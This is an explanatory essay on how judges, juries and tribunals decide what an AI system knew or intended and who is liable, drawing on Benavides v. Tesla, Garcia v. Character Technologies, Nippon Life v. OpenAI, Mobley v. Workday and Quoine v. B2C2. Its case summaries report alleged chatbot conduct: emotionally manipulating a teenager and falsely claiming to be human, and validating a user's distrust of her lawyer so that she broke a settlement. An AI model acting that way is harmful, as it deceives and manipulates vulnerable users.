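# How judges, juries and tribunals decide what an AI system knew, intended or was responsible for

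## What adjudicators are asked to decide about an AI system

Courts and tribunals now hear disputes over many kinds of harm involving AI systems. For example, a partly automated car hits a bystander, a company's chatbot gives a customer false information, or a companion app talks for months with a teenager who then dies by suicide. The adjudicators who decide these disputes (judges, jurors, tribunal members, arbitrators) rarely have technical training. Most of the law they apply was developed for human conduct and depends on what somebody knew, what they meant to do and whether they took enough care, none of which applies neatly to an AI system.

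A federal jury in Miami decided one such dispute, *Benavides v. Tesla*, in August 2025. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S towards a T-junction in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, a set of features that keeps the car in its lane and at a distance from the vehicle ahead. He was pressing the accelerator, which took the car to 62 miles an hour and overrode its 45-mile-an-hour limit, when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. According to the court's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025), the car detected a stop sign, the road's edge, a pedestrian and a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. It gave no warning of them, and its emergency brakes never engaged. The car struck the Tahoe, which hit two people standing nearby, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, and seriously injuring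 Dillon Angulo.

### The questions inside one verdict

An onlooker might ask only whose fault the crash was. An adjudicator has to take that apart, because different rules govern the pieces.

Six years after the crash, the parties still disagreed about which Autopilot functions stayed on once McGee pressed the accelerator, and whether pressing it had disabled the emergency brake. The case also involved what McGee and Tesla knew. McGee testified that he understood the car was not self-driving and that noticing a stop sign was his job. He also thought Autopilot would stop for a parked car. Tesla's records showed 23 "strikeouts" for inattentive driving in the three months McGee had owned the car. After a strikeout, he would often pull over, shift into Park and back into Drive, and continue using Autopilot.

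Whose act it was is a separate question. McGee had his foot on the pedal while the software steered. The question can be less important in a car crash, because the driver and the manufacturer are each responsible for their own part. It becomes central when a chatbot makes a promise or a trading program concludes a sale.

As for carelessness, McGee was not watching the road, and Tesla let drivers engage Autopilot on two-lane county roads although its manual said that Autosteer, the steering function, was only for highways and limited-access roads. But a party can be careless without causing the crash. The plaintiffs' own experts accepted that McGee could have been distracted and crashed without Autopilot, and when Tesla (2025) asked the judge to set the verdict aside, it argued that McGee alone had caused the crash.

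The jury held McGee 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent, and put the plaintiffs' losses at $129 million, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett's *Tesla’s “Nuclear” Verdict* (2025). Tesla's share came to about $43 million. McGee had settled earlier and was not a defendant, as Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) explains, but the jury still assigned him a percentage. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla.

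Whether these questions concern a state of mind depends on the area of law. *Mental states* (Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues, 2026), a review of psychology and legal doctrine, describes the pattern in Anglo-American law. Most crimes require a guilty state of mind, or mens rea. Negligence claims compare the defendant's conduct with what a reasonable person would have done, whatever the defendant was thinking. Liability for breach of contract generally arises regardless of intent, and rules on defective products tend to disregard intent too.

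The jury in *Benavides* had to apply a mix of these standards. Under Florida law, a car's design is defective if the car performs less safely than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger. Neither test depends on what anyone knew. The jury could award punitive damages, however, only on clear and convincing evidence of either gross negligence, meaning conscious disregard for or indifference to safety, or intentional misconduct, meaning that Tesla actually knew its conduct was wrong and likely to injure. Punitive damages made up more than four fifths of what Tesla owed, so that share depended on a finding about the company's attitude.

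### Why no finding can stop at the machine

An adjudicator cannot hold an AI system itself liable, because it is not a legal person, meaning a human or organisation that can hold rights, be sued and owe damages. It also owns nothing with which to pay damages. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a status of "electronic persons" for the most autonomous robots, but the Commission never proposed one. In 2024 Utah barred its public bodies from recognising AI as a legal person. A legislature could still make software a legal person, since companies are legal persons and have no human mind. Until one does, adjudicators have to consider the responsibility of the people and organisations behind the system.

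A finding about an AI system is therefore a step towards a finding about a person or organisation. The car's detection of the Tahoe mattered because it bore on whether Tesla could have built the car to sound a warning. An adjudicator who concludes that "the AI was to blame" must still decide whether responsibility lies with the developer who built the system, the deployer who offered it to others, the user who gave it instructions, or someone else, and if none of them is held responsible, the victim bears the loss.

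### Who decides, and how little gets decided

In an American civil case of this kind, the judge checks before trial whether expert witnesses are qualified, whether their methods are reliable and whether their evidence would help the jury. Tesla asked the judge to exclude Mary Cummings, an expert whose opinion was that McGee had grown complacent about what Autopilot could do. She conceded that she had no empirical data showing that the name "Autopilot" confused users. The judge granted Tesla's request in part, and Cummings still testified at trial. The court described cross-examination as the ordinary remedy for evidence that is shaky but admissible.

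The judge can also end a claim before trial through summary judgment, but only if no reasonable jury could find for the other side. At that stage the judge may not weigh evidence or decide who is telling the truth. Even agreed facts may have to go to a jury if people could draw different inferences from them, and a state of mind is nearly always inferred. After the verdict, the judge may overturn it only if the jury lacked "a legally sufficient evidentiary basis". Insurance Journal (2026) reported that Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in *Benavides*, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it. Tesla appealed, and the case was before the Eleventh Circuit in July 2026, when the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) filed a brief supporting Tesla.

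Civil juries are rare outside the United States. In most countries a judge or tribunal member decides both the law and the facts and gives written reasons. Those decisions reveal more about how adjudicators think than jury verdicts, which usually contain only answers to the court's questions and percentages of fault.

Few disputes reach trial. *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the best-known chatbot case, ended without one. Megan Garcia sued the maker of the Character.AI companion app after the suicide of her 14-year-old son. The company moved to dismiss, so the judge had to decide whether the allegations, if true, would support a claim. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed. She treated the app as a product for claims about defects in it, such as its alleged lack of age checks, but not for claims about ideas expressed in it. The company also argued that free-speech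 law protected the chatbot's output, but she wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" that the output was speech.

People have read more into the order than it contains. Courthouse News reported Conway as saying that the company's language models "are not speech", but the passage it quoted only declines to hold that they are. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* (Goldman, 2025) notes that the order's heading includes the qualifier "at this stage". The case never reached a later stage. A defendant has no automatic right to appeal such a ruling immediately, as FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* notes, and the parties announced a settlement in January 2026. *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026), a survey of court dockets, records the final dismissal that October and finds that no court had by then held a chatbot company liable for a death or injury. Character.AI had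 filed for bankruptcy a few days before the dismissal, so even a plaintiff who later wins against it may struggle to collect.

In July 2026, plaintiffs' lawyers told a California judge that about two dozen suits over harm linked to ChatGPT could soon become 50 or more, according to Swift (2026) in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*. It is unclear how many will produce a verdict. Many cases resembling *Benavides* ended in dismissal or settlement, and Fortune (2025) reported that *Benavides* reached a jury after Tesla turned down an offer to settle for $60 million. Tesla had won two earlier Autopilot trials in California (Insurance Journal, 2025). Reported decisions are thus a poor sample of disputes, because they over-represent cases in which the two sides disagreed sharply about the likely result or one side cared about the precedent. An early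 ruling may also show only what a plaintiff is allowed to try to prove.

### Programs, language models and agents

How a system works determines what it could mean for it to know or intend something. A deterministic program always gives the same output for the same input. In the simplest case, a programmer wrote out the rule, and an expert can find the line of code that produced a result. Asking what such a program knew means asking what data it received and what the programmer wrote it to do with that data. The intentions belong to the programmer or to whoever ran the program.

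A language model, by contrast, is a network of adjustable numbers, set by training on huge amounts of text, that calculates which words are likely to come next. Most products pick among the likely words partly at random, so the same question can bring different answers. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide for criminal lawyers, treats this as one source of unpredictability. Engineers can switch most of the randomness off, so it is probably a lesser difficulty than the fact that nobody wrote the rule behind a particular answer. "The system knew" is also ambiguous, because it could mean that the information was in the training text, in the conversation so far, or in a file the system looked up. Each has a different bearing on what the company behind the system knew.

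An AI agent uses such a model to pursue a goal with limited supervision. The model chooses a step, carries it out through a tool such as a web browser or a payment account, reads the result and chooses the next step. The word "intention" fits an agent better than a calculator because the agent's steps serve a goal and change with circumstances. But the user who set the goal may never have thought of the step that caused the damage, and the developer may not have foreseen it either. According to the Just Security guide, the problem for criminal law is that there may be real victims and no obvious person to punish.

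Even descriptions of what a car perceived can seem to conflict. The court recorded that the Model S "detected" the Tahoe, while Hanson Bridgett, summarising the plaintiffs' argument, wrote that the car "failed to recognize" it. Both can be right, because one part of the software could register an object without another part treating it as something the car was about to hit. Tesla had designed the emergency brake to act on objects in the car's own lane, and the Tahoe was parked off the road. A human driver who had "detected" a parked car in the way would normally also know that they were about to hit it.

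### How people ascribe minds and blame

In folk psychology, people explain everyday behaviour by beliefs, wants and intentions, with little regard for such engineering. Jurors come to court with the same habits of speech that Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, showed in 2016 when he said of the car's radar-based braking that "it just knows that there's something dense that it is going to hit".

Psychologists call the underlying process mind perception. In *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (2007), Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner had people compare thirteen characters, including a baby, a dog, a dead woman, God and a robot, on capacities such as feeling pain, planning and self-control. The answers varied along two dimensions, experience (the capacity to feel) and agency (the capacity to plan and act). Respondents gave the robot a moderate amount of agency and almost no experience.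 The more agency they saw in a character, the more they thought it deserved punishment for causing a death. They also tended to want to spare a character from harm when they saw more experience in it. People may therefore think a machine can deserve blame but cannot suffer a penalty.

*A Theory of Blame* (2014), by Bertram Malle, Steve Guglielmo and Andrew Monroe, describes how blame develops. In its Path Model, an observer who notices that something bad has happened first asks whether an agent caused it and, if so, whether the agent did it intentionally. If the act was intentional, blame depends on the agent's reasons, which may justify the act. If it was unintentional, the observer considers whether the agent had an obligation to prevent the outcome and then whether the agent had the capacity to do so.

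McGee's case follows the unintentional branch. He caused the collision without meaning to, he had a duty to watch the road, and by his own account he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet. A juror could apply the same reasoning to the car. Its job was to assist the driver, and it had sensors and brakes, so it seems to have had the capacity to prevent the collision. The juror would then blame the car, which no verdict form can list as a wrongdoer.

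Kupfer and colleagues review evidence that people also reason backwards, from the outcome to the person's state of mind. In one experiment by the psychologist Mark Alicke, people attributed worse states of mind to a speeding driver who caused an accident when he was hurrying home to hide cocaine than when he was hurrying to hide an anniversary present. Markus Kneer and Edouard Machery found that severe harm led people to see more negligence in the same conduct, and to punish it more harshly even after accounting for the difference in perceived negligence. Better evidence about causation, intention and capacity should improve verdicts if people mostly work through those questions in order, but it will help less if a terrible injury influences how they answer them.

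An ascription, a person's judgement that something has a mental state, can mislead an adjudicator whether or not machines really have minds. It can lead to a wrong prediction of what the system will do, as when McGee assumed that the car would stop for a parked vehicle. It can also lead to a departure from the legal rule. A juror who reasons that Tesla had "actual knowledge" because the car's sensors had picked up the Tahoe has answered a question that was not in the punitive damages instruction. Finally, it can lead people to treat like cases differently, as when two cars fail in the same way and people think the one with the more human-sounding name or voice knew better. An ascription can avoid one of these failures and still lead to another. For example, thinking of a chess program as wanting to protect its queen may predict its next move very well but be worthless as a ground for liability.

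### What short stories can show about trials

Juries seldom explain their verdicts, so the verdict in *Benavides* does not show whether any juror thought of the car as having known about the Tahoe. Much of the evidence on such thinking comes from vignette studies, in which people judge a short written story whose details the researchers vary. For example, half the participants might read that a human made a harmful decision, while the other half read that an AI system made the same one. If participants are assigned to the versions at random, a reliable difference in blame comes from that detail. No real trial allows this comparison, but some studies resemble a trial more closely by asking participants to act as mock jurors and decide a case under legal instructions.

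One drawback is that a story can state as fact what the parties at a trial would dispute. It can say that the company knew of the danger, whereas the *Benavides* parties fought over what the car's records showed. Kupfer and colleagues warn that most experiments use simplified, easily read material, while real wrongdoing is often ambiguous. They expect mental states to count for even less outside the laboratory, since people under mental strain judge accidents more harshly even when they can still tell that the harm was accidental. That is a conjecture, and features of a trial may have the opposite effect. Jurors hear both sides, receive instructions on the law and have to persuade one another; the *Benavides* jury deliberated for about seven hours. A one-point difference on a seven-point blame scale also does not translate into a percentage of fault or a sum in damages. The studies are better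 evidence of which details raise or lower people's ascriptions than of how often a verdict would change.

The results also may not apply to other groups of people. Kupfer and colleagues cite a comparison of ten societies in which people in Los Angeles and rural Ukraine gave more weight to a wrongdoer's state of mind than people in eight small-scale communities did. A finding about American volunteers is weak evidence about adjudicators elsewhere, and weaker still about professional judges who have to justify their decisions in writing.

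## The comparisons courts use: tool, product, employee, learner

Judges who give written reasons often deal with an unfamiliar machine by comparing it with something the law already has a rule for. Email is an example. American constitutional law protects a sealed letter from being read by police, but not a postcard, which anyone who handles it can read. In *Robots as Legal Metaphors*, the law professor Ryan Calo (2016) describes how the US Justice Department argued that email was like a postcard, and how some courts accepted this and gave email less protection without needing evidence about mail servers.

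Courts usually compare an AI system to a tool, a product, an employee or other agent, or a human learner. Each comparison involves an assumption about what kind of mind, if any, the machine has, and each brings in a different legal rule. Courts tend to choose early, often on a motion to dismiss. If a judge decides at that stage that a chatbot is not a product, the product claims end before anyone has had to disclose how the chatbot works.

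### Tool

A tool has no knowledge or aims, so a judge who sees a machine as a tool looks for both in the people behind it. An early example is Judge Murrah's 1972 opinion in *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Company v. Alfred E. Bockhorst*, a federal appeal about a lapsed car insurance policy.

Bockhorst had stopped paying his premiums. At about 12:45 a.m. on 4 October 1969, he was in an accident that killed a pedestrian. Later that morning he posted a cheque for six months' cover and told State Farm's local agent what had happened. The agent forwarded the cheque to the regional office but did not mention the accident or when he had received the payment. By the following Monday, a claims adjuster and the claims superintendent knew about the accident, and the head of the department that issued policies knew there was a question about cover. That department processed the cheque anyway.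 Its computer, which had no data about the accident, issued a notice reinstating the policy from 12:01 a.m. on 4 October, before the accident. State Farm posted the notice on 10 October and waited more than a month before telling Bockhorst that the accident was not covered.

Under Kansas law, a company waives a right only if it knows all the facts and intends to give the right up. State Farm argued that the department running the computer had learned of the accident too late, and that the reinstatement was the unavoidable result of a mechanical process. Murrah rejected both arguments. He answered the second by writing, "If the computer does not think like a man, it is man's fault." On the first, he held that what several employees knew counted as the company's knowledge, whether or not that department had heard it. This is a form of imputation, a legal rule that treats one party's act, words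 or knowledge as another's.

The ruling is more convincing on knowledge than on intention. People at State Farm knew about the accident, but none of them chose to cover it, and the adjuster and the claims superintendent both doubted that the policy applied. Murrah attributed the reinstatement to "errors and oversights" by staff, yet he also held that State Farm had given up its right intentionally. The comparison with a tool helped him get from staff errors to the company's intention, because if a computer cannot decide anything, its output has to be somebody's act, and here it could only be State Farm's.

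Murrah assumed that a computer does only what people tell it to do. In *Robots in American Law* (2016), Calo found similar assumptions across half a century of cases, including disputes over whether a robot is "animate" for import tariffs and whether a salvage team possesses a shipwreck it has visited only with an uncrewed submarine. He concluded that judges' understanding of robots was poor and increasingly outdated. According to *Ryan Calo on 'Robots In American Law'*, the University of Miami School of Law's announcement of a talk on the survey, judges commonly think a robot can act only exactly as directed.

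Some machines are fairly described as tools. In 1987 a Maryland court considered whether the singing mechanical puppets at Chuck E. Cheese restaurants triggered a state tax on food served with a performance. It held that a pre-programmed robot has no skill and so cannot perform. Calo is concerned with what he calls emergent behaviour, when a system solves or creates a problem in a way its programmers never envisaged. He imagines a car, programmed to experiment with saving energy, that starts its own engine in a garage to recharge the battery and kills its owner with carbon monoxide. A judge who treats the car as a tool will look for a person who meant or foresaw the death, and may not find one.

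The tool comparison can also help a defendant. The insurer Nippon Life sued OpenAI in Illinois in March 2026 over ChatGPT's help to Graciela Dela Torre, who had settled a disability claim against the insurer two years earlier. According to the complaint, Nippon Life (2026), her lawyer told her that the case could not be reopened. She uploaded his letter to ChatGPT, asked whether he was gaslighting her, and was told that he was. She then dismissed her lawyers and filed dozens of motions that ChatGPT had drafted. Nippon accuses OpenAI of, among other things, tortious interference with contract (wrongfully inducing someone to break a contract). To succeed on that claim, it must show that OpenAI knew of the contract and intentionally induced the breach.

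In May 2026, OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss the case. Kalish (2026), in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, quotes OpenAI's argument that ChatGPT "does not and cannot have the requisite level of knowledge and intent". To support this, OpenAI said that ChatGPT is a program that finds patterns in text and predicts the most appropriate sequence of words. Nippon had described ChatGPT almost word for word the same way in its complaint, and had then alleged that ChatGPT was "aware" of the settlement because Dela Torre had described it in the chat.

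State Farm lost and OpenAI hopes to win on the same premise, that a computer has no mind. The difference is who was using the computer, and calling it a tool does not settle that. State Farm ran its computer for its own business, so it was responsible for the output. OpenAI runs ChatGPT, but Dela Torre gave it instructions. RTÉ's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit* reports OpenAI's position that she was entitled to use ChatGPT as a tool, and that whether her arguments were appropriate was a question about her actions.

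OpenAI's argument about knowledge is also incomplete, because the claim depends on what OpenAI, the defendant, knew. As Kalish recounts, Nippon replied that OpenAI is responsible for its tool, showed its intent through how it trained the model, and knew of the chats through its monitoring. This is a better legal argument than saying that ChatGPT was aware of something, but it may be harder to prove. Training a model to help with legal drafting is not obviously the same as intending a particular woman to break her settlement, and a company can store a conversation that no employee ever reads. Singapore's courts faced a related problem in *Quoine v. B2C2*, where trading programs had made the contracts. The Illinois case was still pending in October 2026.

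Kalish objects that OpenAI is inconsistent in promoting ChatGPT as a way to widen access to justice while describing it as a mere predictor of words. The two descriptions are compatible, since a book of legal forms can be useful without knowing anything. The comparison with a book is limited, though, because a book does not read a lawyer's letter and advise the client that the lawyer is manipulating her.

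### Product

Product liability avoids much of this difficulty because it does not depend on the machine having a mind. Under strict liability, a company that makes or sells a defective product has to pay for the injuries the product causes, even if the company was careful. This is why it mattered so much whether Character.AI was a product in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the case over the death of a 14-year-old who had used the companion app. According to the 2025 order of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, the defendants' main arguments were that the app was not a product and that free-speech law barred all the claims.

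Judge Conway treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. This allowed claims against more than one company. Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product* (2025) explains that the claims against Google could proceed on the theory that it had made a component part, because it was allegedly substantially involved in integrating its models into the app. Comparing the app to a human adviser would not have supported this kind of claim against a supplier.

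The product comparison fits less well when the alleged defect is in what the chatbot wrote. An engineer can test whether an app has an age check, but a chatbot's replies depend on what the user types and can differ each time. In May 2026, Google argued in another suicide case that such changing outputs are not a suitable target for product liability (Mealey's, 2026). Conway's distinction between design and ideas works for the easy cases, but it is harder to apply to Garcia's allegation that many of the app's characters insisted they were real people when users asked. The chatbot wrote those statements, but they may also result from how the company designed it.

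Garcia's lawyers described the app both as a designed product and in terms that suggest a person. They alleged design choices that made it seem human, such as characters that wrote "Uhm" and an ellipsis that imitated typing. They also quoted messages in which a character declared its love for the boy and asked him to stay loyal to it, which most readers would take as one person manipulating another. Other plaintiffs do the same. Nippon called ChatGPT a product of OpenAI, but also said that OpenAI, through ChatGPT, acted as Dela Torre's "legal assistant and advisor". Mealey's describes a suit by the parents of a 19-year-old who died of an overdose after allegedly taking ChatGPT's advice on combining drugs. They claim strict liability, which treats ChatGPT as a product, and unlicensed practice of medicine, which treats it more like a doctor.

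American plaintiffs may plead alternative theories, and these two do not always conflict. A slot machine can manipulate gamblers without wanting anything, because its designers arranged the lights and payouts to do so. But a juror who hears that a chatbot "encouraged" someone may start looking for the chatbot's motive. A defective design claim requires no motive, and a claim that the company acted intentionally requires a motive on the company's part, not the chatbot's. Conway followed this distinction. MLex's *Character Technologies, Google must face US claims over teen's suicide* (2025) reports that she dismissed the claim of intentional infliction of emotional distress because nothing alleged about the defendants' conduct was outrageous enough.

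The chatbot's supposed lack of a mind also affected the free-speech argument. Conway left open whether the chatbot's output is protected speech, but Tech Justice Law Project, a group on the plaintiff's side, reads her order as holding that it is not, because no human intention lies behind it. Her ruling on products is a preliminary decision by one trial judge. Other judges are free to reject it, and no appeal court reviewed it before the case settled. *Trump's Order Can't Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* (2026), a lawyer's commentary published by Bloomberg Government, therefore overstates the ruling by calling it a "complete game-changer".

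### Employee and agent

An employer is generally liable for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer was careful. Applied to an AI system, that rule would make the deployer pay without proof of a defect. But the rule normally requires the employee to have done something wrong, so a court may have to ask whether the employee was careless or meant harm. Of the comparisons that bear most directly on liability, this one therefore requires courts to decide the most about the machine's state of mind. It also departs from the usual legal meaning of "agent", a person who acts on someone else's behalf and under their control. The American Law Institute's 2006 restatement of agency law treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it.

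In *Mobley v. Workday*, the best-known American ruling on AI and agency, the alleged agent was the company Workday, and its software was the means by which it did the work. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs with companies that used Workday's hiring software. All of them rejected him, one at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he had applied. He alleged that the software discriminated by race, age and disability. Workday was not the employer for any of these jobs, but federal discrimination statutes define "employer" to include an employer's agents. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in northern California ruled that Mobley had plausibly alleged that Workday was such an agent.

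How the software operated still mattered. Lin relied on the allegation that employers had handed Workday the traditional hiring task of rejecting candidates, and that its software took part in the decision instead of applying the employers' criteria by rote. A vendor whose program only sorts applicants by the employer's criteria would have a stronger argument that it merely supplied a tool. Lin did not need to find that the software knew or wanted anything. She dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination but allowed a claim of disparate impact, which concerns practices that disadvantage a protected group regardless of intent. In May 2025 she gave preliminary approval for other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim.

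The comparison with a human recruiter still has limits. A recruiter can explain a rejection under questioning and usually works for one employer or a few. One vendor's software may screen applicants for thousands of employers, so a single flaw could shut the same person out of much of a job market.

Nippon's claim about unlicensed legal practice uses a human comparison more directly. It relies on an Illinois statute from the 1800s that bars any unlicensed "person" from practising law. Kalish writes that if a friend had given Dela Torre the same help, the case would be clear-cut. OpenAI answered that ChatGPT "is not a person". Illinois also has a 1917 statute that bars corporations from providing legal services. Nippon did not plead that statute, but under it a judge could ask what OpenAI provided without first deciding whether ChatGPT resembles an unlicensed friend.

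Deployers have also compared AI systems to people. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a Canadian tribunal understood the airline to be suggesting that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and rejected that suggestion.

### Learner

In copyright cases, courts compare the machine with a human reader. Companies train language models on copies of books, often without permission, and American law excuses some copying as "fair use". Judges weigh four factors, including whether the new use is transformative, meaning that it serves a different purpose from the original, and how it affects the market for the original. In June 2025, two federal judges in northern California ruled within days of each other on whether training was fair use, and they disagreed about whether it resembles human learning.

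In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, authors complained that Anthropic's models would flood the market with competing works. Judge William Alsup accepted the comparison to a learner, replying that they might as well complain that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce an explosion of competing works. He said copyright does not protect authors from that kind of competition. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria called the analogy inapt because teaching children to write is nothing like making a product with which one person can generate countless competing works in a fraction of the usual time. He considered market harm the most important factor in fair use and thought Alsup had brushed it aside.

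The comparison assumes that a model, like a reader, takes something general from a book and does not merely store it, so the developer should have a freedom that the law gives readers. One weakness is that a person can read a book without copying it, while a developer has to make copies to train a model. Another is scale, which was the one that persuaded Chhabria. This disagreement was less about whether a model "really" learns than about how much competing text its users could produce.

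Even so, both judges ruled that the training before them was fair use. Chhabria thought that training without permission would often be unlawful, but he found that the authors suing Meta had not produced enough evidence of harm to their market. Alsup did not extend his comparison to the permanent library that Anthropic built from pirated books. As Bloomberg Government notes, he held that fair use did not excuse building it, and Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle.

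### Whether the comparison or the result comes first

In two copyright rulings, the judges took opposite positions on the comparison, but each held that the developer's training was fair use. This is some evidence against the view that comparisons drive outcomes. The rival view is that judges reach a result on other grounds and then choose a comparison that makes it sound natural.

Calo offers support for both. For the first, he cites an experiment in which Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky gave 485 people a description of a city with rising crime. Some read that crime was a virus infecting the city, and others that it was a wild beast preying on it. In the virus group, 56 per cent recommended more enforcement rather than social reform, compared with 74 per cent in the beast group. But the participants were choosing a policy, with no legal rule to apply and no opposing lawyer to suggest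 a different metaphor. Gerard Steen and colleagues followed up a later version of the experiment in 2014 and found no effect of the metaphor. The history of email and postcards doesn't settle the question either, because a judge already inclined to allow the search had a reason to prefer the postcard comparison.

Calo's search for cases in which judges called people robots provides evidence on the other side. In *Frye v. Baskin* (1950), a teenage girl who could not drive crashed a Jeep while following a boy's directions. A jury cleared her, and the appeal court upheld the verdict, explaining that she had controlled the car as if she were a robot and that the boy was really the driver. In cases about Ponzi schemes, where a fraudster pays earlier investors with later investors' money, judges treated companies as the fraudster's robots, with no guilty knowledge of their own. Once the companies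 were out of the fraudster's control, they became separate legal persons again and could sue. Because judges applied the comparison only while it was useful, it looks more like a justification for their decisions than a cause of them.

In *Bockhorst*, Judge Murrah had already found that State Farm's staff knew the facts, and the company had left Bockhorst's reinstated policy in place for over a month. He could probably have ruled against State Farm on those grounds without discussing how computers think.

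In *Garcia* and *Mobley*, by contrast, the claims depended on the category. Garcia's product liability claims would have failed if the app had not been a product, however badly the company had designed it. Mobley could not have sued Workday under those statutes if it had been neither an agent nor an employer of some other kind. The judges had to apply the categories, though they had some freedom in how they did so. Lin, for instance, rejected Mobley's alternative argument that Workday was an "employment agency", because he had not alleged that it found workers for employers.

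Comparisons therefore seem to have most influence over which claims survive and what the parties then have to prove. In a copyright case, for example, evidence that machine-written books are displacing an author's own could win the case before a judge who agrees with Chhabria, but would help little before one who shares Alsup's view.

A court can sometimes avoid choosing a comparison. Calo describes *Ferguson v. Bombardier Services Corp.*, a case about a plane crash. The court held the airline liable for loading the plane improperly, though Calo thought the autopilot was the more obvious cause. The court therefore never had to decide whether the autopilot was responsible.

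## Finding knowledge when a program acted

Under some legal rules, the result depends on what somebody knew when a machine acted, so the court must consider the machine's part in events. In contract law, for example, a party cannot enforce a deal if it knows that the other party is seriously mistaken about the terms. Courts developed this rule for people who negotiate with each other. In *Quoine v. B2C2*, two Singapore courts had to apply it to sales that computer programs made late one evening while nobody was watching.

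### Seven trades at 250 times the market rate

Quoine ran an online exchange where customers swapped one cryptocurrency for another. It was also the exchange's main market maker, continually offering to buy and sell so that customers could always find someone to trade with. On 13 April 2017, Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update the program that fetched prices from other exchanges. The program stopped placing orders, and nobody at Quoine noticed because an alert was switched off. Over the next six days, the open orders to trade ether for bitcoin dwindled.

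B2C2, an English trading firm, used its own software on the exchange. Maxime Boonen, one of its founders, had written most of it. The software normally worked out its prices from the 20 best orders on the list. Boonen realised that the list might one day be empty, leaving the software nothing to calculate from, so he gave it a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether. The going rate in April 2017 was about 0.04 bitcoin.

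On the evening of 19 April, the shortage of orders led Quoine's system to calculate that two customers who had borrowed ether no longer had enough collateral. The system automatically bought ether for them at the best price available, which by then was B2C2's fallback price. According to the trial judgment, the Singapore International Commercial Court's *B2C2 Ltd v Quoine Pte Ltd* (2019), B2C2 sold about 309 ether for about 3,092 bitcoin in seven trades. At the going rate, it would have received about 12 bitcoin. One of the two customers had only about 13.5 bitcoin in its account.

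Quoine cancelled the trades the next day. B2C2 sued, relying on a term in the exchange's agreement that made a filled order "irreversible".

### The programmer's knowledge

Quoine's main defence was that the two customers had mistakenly believed they would be buying at close to the market price. Singapore law has two versions of this defence. Under the common law version, the contract counts as never having existed if the other party actually knew of the mistake. The version in equity, a more flexible body of rules that developed alongside the common law, requires only constructive knowledge, meaning that a reasonable person in the other party's position would have known of the mistake. A court may then set the contract aside, but only if the other party also behaved unconscionably.

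Under the rule, someone at B2C2 had to know something, or be at fault for not knowing it, and nobody there knew about the trades until they were over. If that settled the matter, a firm could escape the rule by trading through software. Quoine proposed that the court imagine the parties meeting on a trading floor just before the deal and ask what they would have known. The trial judge, Simon Thorley, thought this artificial, because the parties had chosen to trade without meeting. He compared the software with a kitchen blender. To learn what someone meant by running a blender, a court would look to the person who put in the ingredients and switched it on. For trading software, he thought it should look to the programmer, who made the software work as it did.

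In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), four of the five judges in the Singapore Court of Appeal agreed that when deterministic programs make a contract, the programmer's knowledge is what counts. They extended the period that Thorley had considered, so that it runs from the writing of the program until the contract is formed. They thought it would be wrong to ignore the knowledge of a programmer, or someone else running the program, who learned of a mistake after the code was written and let the program carry on in order to profit.

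Under their test, a court asks whether the programmer, when writing the program, had actual or constructive knowledge that the offer "would only ever be accepted by a party operating under a mistake", and whether the programmer was acting to take advantage of such a mistake. The programmer need only have known of the type of mistake, not foreseen the particular one, since "programmers are not expected to be prophets".

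Boonen did not have that knowledge. Thorley accepted that he chose the fallback price mainly to keep the software running and to protect B2C2 if a trade went through in very unusual conditions. He first set it at "a very high number", then cut it to 50 bitcoin and later to 10. He knew somebody's error might be one reason for a trade at that price, but he had not thought through the possible reasons and did not believe error was the only one. There was also no evidence that he learned of Quoine's problem before the trades. He had changed B2C2's code on 13 April, the day of Quoine's oversight, but Thorley accepted this was a coincidence.

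The words "only ever" make the test hard to meet. A programmer who expects most buyers at a given price to be mistaken, but can imagine one who is not, seems to fall outside it. Elsewhere the majority said more loosely that it would be enough if the programmer contemplated that a mistake "might arise" and designed the program to exploit it. The two versions would produce different results for a trader who sets absurd prices on many exchanges and waits for somebody's system to fail, because that trader is counting on errors but does not know that every sale will result from one.

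The majority also rejected the common law defence for a reason that did not depend on knowledge. The mistake had to concern a term of the contract, and in the majority's view the customers were wrong only about how reliably the exchange would operate, since both programs had worked as designed and had produced the price. The judges recognised that this might be enough to defeat the common law defence, but went on to consider B2C2's knowledge on the assumption that there had been a relevant mistake. A later court could therefore treat their test for knowledge as guidance and depart from it more easily than from a ruling that decided the case.

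### Lord Mance's dissent

The fifth judge, Lord Mance, would have let Quoine cancel the trades. He relied on an email that B2C2 sent at 6.15 the next morning, asking Quoine to call urgently about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Mance thought it showed that anyone who looked at the trades would have known at once that something had gone badly wrong. The majority gave the email little weight because Boonen wrote it after the contracts had been formed, and added that it did not read like the reaction of a man who had planned to exploit a breakdown.

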